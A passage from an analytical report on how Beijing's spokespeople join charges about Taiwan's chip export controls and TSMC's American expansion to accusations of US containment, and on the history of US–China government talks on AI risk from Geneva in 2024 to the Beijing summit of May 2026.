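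Zhang's statement in July that the DPP was hollowing out the economy is therefore wrong as a description of 2026. Zhu predicted in December that the economy would be hollowed out if the transfers continued, and the figures do not rule that out.

Her prediction would be much more plausible if TSMC started a new process in America at the same time as in Taiwan or earlier, if it moved its main research out of Taiwan, or if demand for AI chips slumped. In a slump, TSMC would have to cancel or delay plants somewhere, and the tariff quota would reward it for keeping the American ones. A shortage of electricity in Taiwan could have a similar effect even without a slump. When an analyst asked Wei in January about power for data centres, he said he worried about Taiwan's electricity first.

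## Taiwan's own chip export controls and the joining of the two charges

Until mid-2025, Chinese officials complained mainly about what the DPP was letting Washington take from Taiwan. That June, Taipei restricted exports to two leading mainland technology companies under its own law. Beijing could now accuse the DPP of both giving TSMC away and helping to contain China. Over the next year and a half, its spokespeople sometimes made both charges in one answer.

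### Huawei and SMIC on Taipei's list

Taiwan keeps a list of companies and people that its exporters may not supply with "strategic high-tech commodities" without government permission. In June 2025 it added 601 names from Russia, Pakistan, Iran, Myanmar and mainland China, bringing the total to 10,844, according to WorldECR's *Taiwan adds China's Huawei and SMIC to its export control list* (2025). The new names included Huawei and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker.

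Taipei said it was acting to protect national security and counter weapons proliferation, and that it had drawn mainly on the lists of the UN Security Council and friendly countries. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan adds Huawei, SMIC to export control list* (2025) cited a Bloomberg report that gave a more specific purpose: limiting the two companies' ability to develop advanced AI chips. The American controls of 2022 also combined security reasons with an interest in slowing Chinese AI.

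The listing changed little for TSMC's most advanced chips, because American rules already kept TSMC from making them for Huawei. But Taiwan's list applies whether or not a product depends on American technology, so it can also stop Taiwanese goods that the foreign direct product rule does not cover.

The Foreign Ministry replied first, on 17 June, when a Bloomberg reporter asked about the listing and described it as a response to American pressure. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered in two sentences, recorded in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on June 17, 2025*. In the longer one, he accused the United States of overstretching national security, abusing export controls and "maliciously blocking and suppressing China", although Taipei had made the decision. In the other, he said that the DPP's "kneeling and ingratiating themselves with the U.S." would only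 ruin Taiwan's interests.

The TAO responded eight days later and said more about Taiwan. Zhu Fenglian said that "technological blockades" could not halt innovation on the mainland and that the DPP was damaging Taiwanese companies, according to Xinhua's *Mainland denounces DPP for undermining cross-Strait trade ties* (2025). She promised "effective measures" but did not name any. She also called the blacklist "despicable", according to AFP's *China calls Taiwan's tech blacklist 'despicable'* (2025).

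At the same briefing a reporter asked Zhu about American tariffs, and she accused the DPP of selling out the island's strategic industries. Global Times' *Mainland slams DPP for 'selling out' Taiwan amid US tariffs* (2025) put that accusation and the complaint about export curbs in its opening sentence, which made them look like a single complaint.

"Kneeling" implies that Taipei acted on Washington's orders. Taipei may well have been under pressure, but it was slow to act, since Washington had blacklisted Huawei in 2019 and SMIC in 2020, years earlier. Taipei also had its own reason to act, because chips made by TSMC, a Taiwanese company, had ended up with Huawei.

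### Pax Silica

In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that want secure supply chains for chips and AI. Its members sign a declaration of principles. They also commit to reducing "excessive dependencies, including on China", Focus Taiwan reported in June 2026. Nine new signatories joined that month, including the European Union, Germany and the Netherlands, and by November the group had 25 signatories.

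Taiwan took part in the first summit at Washington's invitation but did not sign. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who presented the initiative, said Washington did not want to duplicate the economic talks it was already holding with Taipei. He then asked a reporter for "a little bit of room to let sensitive conversations unfold on a bilateral basis", according to Focus Taiwan. His request suggests the reasons were diplomatic as well as practical. Japan, South Korea and the other signatories have formal relations with Beijing, and some of them presumably did not want to sign alongside Taiwan.

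The two sides signed a joint statement in Virginia on 27 January 2026 endorsing the declaration's principles, as a substitute for Taiwan signing the declaration itself. Focus Taiwan noted that the statement did not say whether Taiwan would become a signatory. The State Department's website lists Taiwan as a "Non-Signatory Participant", a category that lets it send a deputy minister to summits without signing the declaration.

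When a reporter asked the TAO about the Pax Silica summit on 24 December 2025, Peng Qing'en objected to Taiwan's presence rather than to the summit's purpose. He said that China opposed the United States "providing a stage" for supporters of Taiwan independence, according to Taiwan Security Monitor's translation. The reporter had mentioned Taipei's claim to a key role in a "global democratic semiconductor supply chain". Peng replied that this chain really meant selling off Taiwan's best industries in exchange for foreign support for separatism. CGTN's *China criticizes U.S. summit for platform given to Taiwan separatists* (2025) also led with the complaint about the stage.

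Peng did not accuse Washington of containing China or mention export controls. This is surprising, because Pax Silica fits the combined accusation better than almost anything else in the record. The United States leads it, Taiwan takes part, and it concerns chips and AI and is partly about China. His omission suggests that the TAO did not routinely join the two charges at the end of 2025. A careful official might also have kept the two policies separate, because export controls deny chips to China, while Pax Silica mostly tries to make other countries less dependent on Chinese supplies.

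### From a blacklist to a criminal offence

US law already forbids shipping restricted Nvidia servers from Taiwan to China without US permission. But an unauthorised shipment was not a crime under Taiwan's own law, according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China to align* (2026). In June 2026, Taiwan's government was therefore considering much stricter controls to give its authorities more power against smugglers. The Straits Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China to align* (2026) reported that the controls would apply to every customer in China, not just the companies on Taiwan's list.

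On 17 June a reporter asked the TAO about the plan and said people in Taiwan had called it a "token of allegiance" (投名状) to Washington. Chinese officials use the same phrase for TSMC's investment in America. The state-run China News Service reported Chen Binhua's reply that, if the report was true, the DPP had lost all reason in trying to "decouple and sever supply chains" (脱钩断链) in order to "rely on the United States to seek independence" (倚美谋独). He said the controls would speed up the loss of Taiwan's advantages in its core industries.

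With that prediction, Chen presented Taiwan's export controls as another cause of hollowing out, alongside the factories in Arizona. The argument is not very convincing for AI chips. Legal exporters already needed an American licence, so a Taiwanese criminal law would mainly put smugglers out of business, and Taiwan's chip industry hardly depends on them. Chen would have a better case if the controls covered materials and equipment that Taiwanese suppliers can still legally sell to the mainland.

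By November some DPP legislators wanted to amend Taiwan's trade law to require permission to export certain chips, key materials for silicon wafers, components and manufacturing equipment to the mainland. Offenders could get up to ten years in prison and a fine of NT$5 million to NT$10 million, even if they sent the goods through a third country. Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, summarised Taiwanese press reports of the bill on 2 November, the day of a public hearing.

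The government was more cautious than these legislators. Its trade office said existing law let it decide which goods and destinations to control, and that it was studying an expansion. In July the economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, had called for a full review of the limits on selling chipmaking equipment to the mainland. He added that other ministries would have to assess the plan because it affected companies' interests.

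Two days after the hearing, *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026) reported that Kung's ministry planned to align Taiwan's rules with the American foreign direct product rule, under the February 2026 trade agreement with Washington. This is the best evidence for the claim that Taiwan is an American instrument, since Taipei would be copying an American rule because of an agreement it signed under the threat of tariffs. The agreement had stalled by April, but the ministry cited it again on 6 December, when it said it was reviewing wider controls on advanced chips, according to *Taiwan reviews chip export controls after Nvidia scandal* (Hürriyet Daily News).

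Still, Taiwan has its own reasons to stop smuggling. It depends heavily on selling AI hardware, and a reputation for losing track of that hardware would hurt its business. Manufacturers there assemble Nvidia's chips into servers, and on 4 December Nvidia said it was re-examining "certain shipments of controlled products in Taiwan" to see whether they had complied with American rules.

The plan would also weaken one of Beijing's standard complaints, about US "long-arm jurisdiction", because it would not apply when Taiwan punishes its own exporters under its own law. Beijing would have to argue instead that Taipei passed the law on Washington's behalf. That argument is about Taiwan's politics, so it would fall to the Taiwan Affairs Office (TAO).

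### Rare earths and the word "contain"

The TAO's language moved closer to the containment charge in the autumn of 2026, first in an argument about China's own export controls. On 22 October, Reuters reported that TSMC was looking for ways to avoid rare-earth parts in its factory equipment so that Chinese restrictions could not disrupt its plants. Motors in automated factories commonly use rare-earth magnets, and China had required export licences for some of these magnets since 2025, according to Smith's version of the story, *TSMC seeks factory-equipment alternatives to thwart China's rare earths grip, sources say* (2026). Three industry executives said TSMC had asked suppliers about motors made without such magnets, according to China Economic Review's *TSMC seeks alternative to rare earths* (2026).

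Chen told the TAO's briefing on 28 October that such reports were false and had "ulterior motives". He said China's measures were meant to "regulate exports", not to "prohibit exports". According to Global Times' *Chinese mainland spokesperson slams reports of TSMC asking suppliers to assess alternatives* (2026), he also said the real risk to the world's chip industry came from those suppressing the mainland's high-tech companies and trying to "contain the mainland's development".

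In Chinese, Chen blamed only "the parties concerned" (有关方面), but he used the word for containment (遏制). He almost certainly meant the United States and may have meant Taipei too. His distinction between regulating and prohibiting doesn't help him much, because Washington can also say that it requires licences without banning all sales. TSMC has reason to worry about either government, since any company that needs a licence risks being refused one.

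On 4 November, Zhu used similar language when a reporter asked about Taipei's own plan to tighten controls on advanced chips. She said such moves obstructed normal business and that attempts to "contain and blockade" the mainland's development would never halt its progress, according to Xinhua's *Mainland slams Taiwan's DPP authorities for sacrificing island's interests to follow U.S* (2026). She also accused the DPP of following American chip policy for political gain.

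In June 2025 Zhu had called Taiwan's controls a technological blockade. In her new answer she treated them as part of an effort to hold back the mainland's development, which is the charge Beijing makes against Washington. However, Xinhua was paraphrasing her, and it is unclear from its wording exactly who she was accusing.

Xinhua ended its report by saying that China's core AI industry had reached more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $179 billion) in 2025, and that the mainland's computing power for AI had grown by 146 percent in the year to September 2026. These figures cannot show that containment has failed, though Xinhua presumably meant them to. That would also require knowing how many of the chips were foreign and how fast computing power would have grown without the controls.

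### Lin Chia-lung's offer to Washington

The day before Zhu's answer, Foreign Affairs published "America's AI Ambitions Depend on Taiwan" by Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung. Lin wrote that the superintelligence race would decide whether democratic or authoritarian countries set the standards of the digital era.

According to Voice of America's summary, Lin borrowed a comparison from Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who describes the AI industry as a five-layer cake of energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. Lin argued that the United States needs an advantage in every layer to beat China, and that it cannot get this without Taiwan, which can quickly make whatever Silicon Valley thinks up.

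Lin was writing for Americans, especially Trump, who has often said that Taiwan "stole" the American chip industry. Lin replied that Taiwan had not weakened that industry and that its factories had lowered America's costs. Calling Taiwan indispensable in a contest with China is a good way to ask Trump for better treatment, though Taipei may also believe it.

Whatever Lin's motive, the article supports Beijing's case better than most of the statements Beijing quotes. A Chinese negotiator who read the article before discussing AI risk with Americans might reasonably wonder whether Washington wanted to make AI safer or to extend its lead. But Lin does not speak for Washington, and in the remarks that Voice of America quoted, the State Department did not repeat Lin's claim about a contest with China.

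Xinhua's report of Zhu's answer on 4 November does not mention the article, which had appeared the day before and covered nearly the same subject. Her remark a month later about Taiwan as a piece in America's game would have worked as a reply to the article, but she made it in an answer about TSMC's plans in Texas.

### Which offices join the charges

The offices can be compared by how they responded to particular events. The table covers the main answers from June 2025 to December 2026.

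| Date | Office | Subject | On holding China back | On Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 June 2025 | Foreign Ministry | Taiwan's listing of Huawei and SMIC | The US is "blocking and suppressing China" | The DPP is "kneeling" to the US |
| 25 June 2025 | TAO | The same listing | "Technological blockades" will fail | The DPP is hurting Taiwanese companies |
| 24 December 2025 | TAO | Pax Silica | Nothing | The DPP is selling industries for support for independence |
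| 17 June 2026 | TAO | Criminal penalties for chip exports | The DPP is cutting supply chains | The DPP relies on the US to seek independence |
| 28 October 2026 | TAO | TSMC and rare earths | Unnamed parties want to "contain the mainland's development" | No accusation |
| 4 November 2026 | TAO | Taiwan's planned chip controls | Attempts to "contain and blockade" will fail | The DPP follows the US for political gain |
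| 17 November 2026 | Foreign Ministry | The US rule on remote access to chips | The US is practising "economic coercion" | Nothing |
| 2 December 2026 | TAO | TSMC's plans in Texas | The US is "using Taiwan to contain China" | Chip production is moving away and the DPP is an "ATM" |

The TAO joins the two charges more often than the other offices do, but it was not the first to do so in this period. Guo joined them in June 2025, more clearly than Zhu did the following week, though even he only put them side by side. Zhu's answer of December 2026, reported by CCTV, went further. It combined "hollowed out" (掏空) with "using Taiwan to contain China" (以台制华) to present the loss of Taiwan's factories as part of an American policy against the mainland.

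The Foreign Ministry usually keeps to one subject when a question raises only one. It left Taiwan out of its reply to the American chip rule of November 2026. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on December 29, 2025*, a reporter asked about military drills near Taiwan that followed an $11.1 billion American arms sale, and Lin Jian called the drills a punitive action against separatists and a defence of China's sovereignty. The Bloomberg reporter's question about Huawei and SMIC, however, already combined American pressure with a Taiwanese decision, so Guo could hardly answer without mentioning both.

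The Commerce Ministry has come close to joining the charges at least once. In 2025 it put several foreign companies on its "unreliable entity list", which China uses to punish firms. They included Dedrone by Axon, which makes anti-drone defences, and TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study them. In *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on Measures Concerning the Unreliable Entity List*, the ministry accused the group of military-technical cooperation with Taiwan and, in the same sentence, of having "assisted foreign governments in suppressing Chinese enterprises". But the sentence lists the offences of several companies together, and each company may have committed only some of them. The ministry did not claim that the work with Taiwan served the suppression.

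More often, the ministry treats arms and chips as separate matters. It punished 11 American companies in 2025, including the drone makers Skydio and BRINC, for military and technological cooperation with Taiwan, according to *The Spokesperson of the Ministry of Commerce responded to a reporter's question* (2025). When Washington moved to close "loopholes" in its chip controls in June 2026, the ministry complained about harm to Chinese companies, trade and supply chains, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026).

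This division exists partly because Beijing's agencies have different responsibilities. Beijing regards Taiwan as an internal matter, so the TAO handles questions about the DPP, while the Commerce Ministry handles questions about American trade rules. Trade officials may privately believe that Taiwan and the chip controls are part of one American strategy but have no occasion to say so.

But the arrangement also has a practical use. Beijing can bargain over a chip rule, but it has made clear that it will not bargain over sovereignty. If the Commerce Ministry tied every chip complaint to Taiwan, Beijing would find it harder to accept a compromise on chips alone. After the Pentagon added Chinese companies to a military blacklist in June 2026, the ministry accused Washington of ignoring the consensus the two presidents had reached in Beijing, according to *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the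 U.S. Department of War's Inclusion*. That accusation suggests the ministry wanted Washington to return to the agreement.

The TAO's answers are therefore weak evidence of how Beijing will approach the AI dialogue. None of the answers in the table, as reported, mentions it. Guo's reply of June 2025 is harder to dismiss, because he speaks for the Foreign Ministry, which deals directly with Washington. He made the combined accusation within days of Taipei's decision, so Chinese diplomats did not need the TAO to suggest it.

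## The Geneva AI talks of 2024

A year before Guo addressed the chip controls and Taiwan in one answer, his ministry led the Chinese side in the first official US–China talks on AI risk. Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed to the talks when they met in Woodside, near San Francisco, on 15 November 2023. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but held no second round while Biden was president.

### What the presidents agreed at Woodside

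Julian Gewirtz, who was senior director for China on Biden's National Security Council (NSC), says that Washington had to push for the talks. In *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a May 2026 ChinaTalk podcast, he recalled that Beijing gave the idea a "cold shoulder" at first. Chinese officials disliked starting talks while competition in AI was intensifying, and they were unhappy about export controls. In his account, they changed their minds after realising that the world expected the two strongest AI powers to show leadership, and that agreeing had little downside for them.

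This is good evidence that the chip controls made Beijing reluctant to talk about AI. But Beijing changed its mind even though Washington had tightened the controls in October 2023, a month before Woodside.

Chris McGuire, a former colleague of Gewirtz's who led policy on AI and China at the same council, gives a different account. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he writes that the Chinese government has "long sought" a dialogue on AI safety. Both men were well placed to know. McGuire may have a later period in mind, or he may mean that Beijing wanted a different sort of dialogue, since he thinks it hoped to use the talks to get American technology.

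At Woodside, Xi raised Taiwan and the export controls one after the other, according to *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023). He called Taiwan the most important and most sensitive issue in the relationship, and told Washington to stop arming the island and support peaceful reunification. He then said that American export controls, investment screening and sanctions seriously hurt China's interests. "Stifling China's technological progress", he said, was a move to contain the country's development and deprive its people of their right to development.

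Xi himself described export controls as containment at the meeting where the two sides agreed to hold the AI talks, more explicitly than he had in Bali. He did not tie the controls to Taiwan, at least in the published account, and he did not make relief from them a condition for the talks. He named AI and climate change as areas for cooperation.

The two governments described the planned talks differently. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the purpose was to address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve their safety. China's readout lists "government talks on AI" as one form of dialogue and cooperation, without the word "risk". Wang Yi, briefing reporters afterwards, put the talks under global governance, next to climate change, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's transcript, *Wang Yi Speaks to the Press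 about the Summit Meeting* (2023).

Wang also said the two sides would hold regular consultations on export control. The White House called the subject "export control *enforcement*", which sounds more like explaining and policing the rules than negotiating them. Beijing still had no obvious place to argue about the rules themselves.

### Who went to Geneva, and what each side raised

American officials tried to settle the question of chips before the meeting. One told reporters that the talks were not meant to promote technical collaboration or joint research on frontier AI, and that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation" (CNBC Africa, *UPDATE 1-US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*). The South China Morning Post (2024) reported, however, that Washington was open to starting a channel to discuss those policies.

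A second official told the same newspaper that America would be more credible in promoting its approach to AI safety around the world "if we're seen as engaging seriously" with China on risk. A suspicious reader in Beijing could take this as an admission that the talks were partly for show, though governments often have such motives and, according to Gewirtz, Beijing had agreed to talk partly for the same reason.

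Tarun Chhabra, the NSC's senior director for technology and national security, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation. Yang Tao, the head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. His department published China's readout on its WeChat account, and Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, translated it.

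According to that readout, China said AI should be beneficial, safe and fair, and wanted the United Nations to take the leading role in governing it. China also took a "stern stance", in this translation, on Washington's limits and pressure on Chinese AI. Other English versions differ in how angry they sound. CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) uses the phrases "solemn position" and American "restrictions and repression".

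*Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks*, a commentary published by RSIS (2024), a Singaporean school of international studies, says China's complaint in the readout "clearly refers" to export controls on advanced AI technologies, though the readout does not contain the word "chips". That is surely right, but China may have been objecting to more than chip controls. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) notes that Biden had ordered limits on American investment in Chinese AI the previous August. Earlier in May, Reuters had reported that Washington was considering restricting exports of the most advanced AI models.

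The Americans raised their own concerns about "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC", according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024). The statement gives no examples of such misuse and does not mention export controls. Neither government's account mentions Taiwan.

### The American account of the meeting

Most of what is publicly known about the conversation comes from Americans who described it two years later, as Washington prepared for new talks. In the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), four people who attended said that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes but soon lost them. The Chinese officials treated the danger of runaway AI as academic and quickly turned the conversation to export controls. McGuire writes that Washington sent "leading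 technical experts" and Beijing sent diplomats who complained about chips. Singer's commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), likewise describes American technical experts meeting Chinese foreign-policy officials who wanted the controls lifted.

This is one side's account, and the official list of participants does not fully fit it. Besides diplomats, Beijing sent people from its science ministry, industry ministry, economic planning agency and internet regulator, which fund and regulate AI in China. It did not list the Commerce Ministry, which usually handles disputes over export controls. Leaving that ministry out would be strange if Beijing had planned to use Geneva to negotiate about chips. The US delegation included officials from the Commerce Department, which writes the controls.

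The list makes the contrast between experts and diplomats look too simple. The American account could still be right, since an official from a science ministry may not know much about AI, and Yang, a diplomat, may have done most of the talking.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, has also given a milder account of the talks. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026), he concedes that Geneva produced no significant results but says that both sides "did manage to identify critical areas of risk that required further work". They could hardly have done this if the Chinese had talked only about chips.

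Chinese commentators viewed the meeting more positively and blamed Washington for its limits. In Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), Li Haidong of China Foreign Affairs University said the United States tended to "weaponize AI" to keep its advantage and suppress China's development. Lü Xiang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences thought American hardliners would not change their attitude but said China still hoped to cooperate. Four months later, Peng (2024), in *China, U.S. Should Get Together on AI*, called the Geneva meeting "a good beginning". All three are scholars rather than officials, and none said the talks were a cover for anything.

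China could have brought up chips at a meeting about AI risk in good faith. The export controls already limited how much advanced AI it could build, so a request to discuss the dangers of advanced AI could sound to a Chinese official like the start of a request to accept more limits. Beijing may also have hoped to trade safety commitments for looser controls. Singer says that Washington should reject any such "chips for safety" deal, "just as it was rejected in 2024". His wording implies that someone had raised the idea by then, though he does not say who.

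### A trap, an abstraction or an opening

Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials "naturally" see any American initiative to limit or restrict a capability as "a trap". This is the American testimony closest to the cover claim, and Sullivan dealt with Wang Yi for years. But he was interpreting Chinese thinking and did not quote a Chinese official.

Beijing could see the AI talks as a trap, meaning that the agreement on offer would itself weaken China, or as a cover, meaning that the talks distract from, or lend respectability to, what Washington is doing through chip controls and Taiwan. Someone could hold the first view without the second. McGuire, who used to work on arms control with Russia, traces the Chinese attitude to a source much older than the chip controls. Military strategists in China, he writes, have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers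 protect their advantages, and they think the Soviet Union weakened itself by making concessions. People who believed that would distrust American proposals on AI even if TSMC had never expanded into Arizona.

Sullivan offered a second explanation in the same interview. He said the Chinese were less "AGI-pilled" than the Americans, meaning less convinced that companies will soon build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual task a person can). They therefore found talk of losing control of AI "a bit abstract". He believed Xi and Wang were sincere in authorising the talks but felt much less urgency than Washington did. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, doubts that the Chinese were so uninterested. He says leaders of China's top AI laboratories openly complain about their lack of computing power, and that China did not fall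 behind on purpose.

McGuire himself thinks Beijing treats safety dialogues as a way to close the gap with the United States. This is almost the opposite of the claim that Beijing sees the talks as a cover, which would give it reason to stay away or attend grudgingly. If Beijing hoped to get chips out of the talks, it would want more of them. McGuire also has a policy to defend, since he wants Washington to tighten the controls as far as possible while talking only about safety.

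These explanations can overlap, because a delegation can find the American agenda abstract, distrust where it leads and still see a chance to complain about chips. The reported behaviour in Geneva fits all of them, so it is poor evidence for choosing between them. It does support the view that the Chinese side considered the chip controls relevant to any talks on AI.

### Taiwan stops a different set of talks

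Two months after Geneva, Beijing broke off separate talks with Washington on nuclear weapons and gave Taiwan as the reason. The two governments had held consultations on arms control and non-proliferation in Washington on 6 November 2023, shortly before Woodside. On 17 July 2024 the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said that China had decided to "hold off discussion" of another round. He said that continued American arms sales to Taiwan had damaged mutual trust and "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" for the consultations, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024* (2024). He was answering a reporter from the state-run China News Service, so the ministry very probably wanted to make the announcement.

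*China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists two US arms packages for Taiwan in June alone: $300 million in spare parts for fighter jets, and $360 million in drones and loitering munitions, which circle over an area before they strike. In April, Biden had signed a law that included $2 billion in military financing for Taiwan. Five days before Lin spoke, Beijing had announced countermeasures against six American military companies and five of their executives.

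At the same briefing, a Bloomberg reporter asked Lin about American plans to press Japan and the Netherlands into stricter limits on selling chip technology to China. Lin repeated the usual charges that Washington was overstretching national security, coercing other countries and making "malicious attempts to block and suppress China's semiconductor industry". He did not mention Taiwan in this answer. He treated arms sales to Taiwan as a reason to stop talks, but he only criticized the chip controls.

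The stated reason is probably not the whole explanation, because the nuclear talks had stalled well before the June arms sales. In January, a White House official was already urging Beijing to respond to American ideas on reducing risk, according to the news report *China says halted nuclear arms talks with US*. Lin was also answering an American accusation that China had turned down a new round, and citing Taiwan let him blame Washington.

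China had its own reasons to avoid nuclear arms control talks. RSIS quotes an estimate that it had about 500 nuclear warheads in early 2024, up from 410 a year before, while the United States had 3,708. A country building up from a much smaller arsenal has little to gain from discussing limits. China may therefore have suspended the consultations because of Taiwan, or it may have used Taiwan as a convenient explanation. Either way, the suspension showed that Beijing was willing to cite Taiwan publicly when it halted talks on a catastrophic risk.

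China did not suspend the AI dialogue as well. When Wang Yi met Sullivan in Beijing on 27 and 28 August, six weeks after the suspension, they agreed to hold a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time", according to *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024). At the same meeting, Wang told Washington to stop arming Taiwan and, separately, to end its suppression of China in trade and technology. In the published account, neither demand was a condition for the AI talks.

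Sullivan said afterwards that there had been a "vigorous give-and-take" over the technology restrictions, and that Chinese officials had taken the same position in the room as in public (*National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's News Conference in Beijing, China*, White House, 2024). His account is a useful check on the official statements, because he would have had reason to describe the Chinese position differently if officials had been telling him privately that chips and Taiwan were parts of one American plan. However, he was being diplomatic and was talking only about technology.

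The second round, planned for "an appropriate time", had no set date and did not happen before Biden left office. After that, Washington was the reluctant side. Sullivan says he advised Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue but found them not "particularly interested". Gewirtz recalls Vice President JD Vance and other senior officials mocking the idea of AI safety. The long gap before the presidents revived the talks in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of Chinese suspicion.

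Beijing may have treated the two channels differently partly because arms sales and arms control are both military matters, so linking them looks natural. China also lost little by suspending nuclear talks it hadn't wanted, while the AI dialogue gave it a place to object to the chip controls and status as one of the world's two AI powers. If this is why, Beijing could still stop the AI dialogue over Taiwan if it came to value it as little as the nuclear talks.

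### Four red lines in Lima

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024, after Trump won the American election. Xi listed seven lessons from the previous four years. The fourth was that neither country should challenge the other's red lines. He named four for China, including Taiwan and the right to development. The fifth was that the two countries should have more dialogue and cooperation, including on AI (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024)).

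Accounts differ on whether the list was new. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, thought this was the first time China had raised it at the presidential level. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), a ministry spokesperson dated it to the Bali meeting of 2022. Xi did discuss all four subjects in Bali, but in its readout at the time China called only Taiwan a red line. By 2024 China also called the right to development a red line.

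The spokesperson's overview also makes it fairly clear that this right covers trade and technology. Under the heading of American suppression of China's "trade and technology development", it records Xi as saying that nobody may deprive the Chinese people of their right to development. He also rejected "small yard, high fences", a play on the Biden administration's name for strict controls on a small number of technologies. This supports Roach's view that the red line on development is about containment. Under a separate heading on Taiwan, the overview records Xi's complaints about President Lai and separatism but does not mention chips.

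In Beijing's view, Washington had been crossing the red line on development for two years. Yet at the same meeting the presidents affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The wording is nearly identical in the two governments' readouts. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) adds that both sides would develop military AI prudently, which the Chinese spokesperson confirmed.

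The commitment was modest, since it came without any means of verification and few people would want to let a machine decide to start a nuclear war. McGuire thinks nuclear weapons are probably the only military field where both countries would willingly give up the advantages of AI. But Sullivan says the sentence took more than a year to negotiate, partly because the Chinese are "inherently sceptical" of American proposals to reduce risk, and partly because Russia had opposed similar language and Beijing would be seen to disagree with its partner.

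If the negotiation took that long, it must have been under way in July, when Beijing suspended the nuclear consultations because of Taiwan. Chinese officials would then have been negotiating a sentence about AI and nuclear weapons while refusing to discuss nuclear arms control in a separate channel. Their distrust slowed the agreement, but neither the chip controls nor the arms sales prevented it.

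China's readout of the Lima meeting summarizes Biden as saying that the United States "does not see its Taiwan policy as a way to compete with China". The White House left this out of its readout. Biden was presumably answering the old charge that Washington uses Taiwan to contain China, and Beijing thought his denial worth recording.

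## The Beijing summit of May 2026 and the offer of Nvidia's H200 chips

For two years after Geneva, the two governments held no official talks on AI risk. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to revive them when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. By then Washington had slightly loosened its chip controls by offering to license sales of the H200, then Nvidia's second most powerful AI chip. China confirmed the talks within days but kept most of the chips out for months.

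### What the presidents agreed on AI

Neither government mentioned AI in its main account of the summit. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' readout of the leaders' talks on 14 May, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), does not mention chips either. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers Boeing aircraft, soybeans, beef and rare earths. It also announces a Board of Trade for "non-sensitive goods", a category that presumably excludes advanced chips.

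The news about AI came from television interviews. On 14 May Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that "the two AI superpowers are going to start talking". He said they would set up a protocol on best practices to keep the most powerful models from "non-state actors" such as terrorists and criminals. Trump was vaguer, telling Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails but that it was hard to impose them when "we are competing with each other", according to the transcripts in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

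China confirmed the agreement on 19 May. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the presidents had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He said the two countries needed to promote AI's development and improve its governance. He did not mention non-state actors or any kind of risk. The two governments had differed in the same way over their plans for the Geneva talks.

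Bessent called the AI talks one of the summit's three most important achievements and expected them to start within four to eight weeks, according to AI Safety in China's newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The talks did not start in that time. On 3 September, Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, found it remarkable that the two countries had gone more than two years without an official conversation on AI (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). She pointed out that her own government had yet to state a clear agenda for the dialogue, which left Washington to propose most of the topics.

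Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, written a week before the summit, suggests why Washington had become interested again. Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, could find flaws in software and might quickly turn them into working attacks. If Washington made its companies review such models before release, the delay would help Chinese rivals unless Beijing did the same. Restricting a dangerous American model would also do little good if criminals could get an equally capable Chinese one. Talks with China would therefore serve American interests, but only if they changed what China actually does.

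### Bessent's reasons, and a reading of them from Fudan

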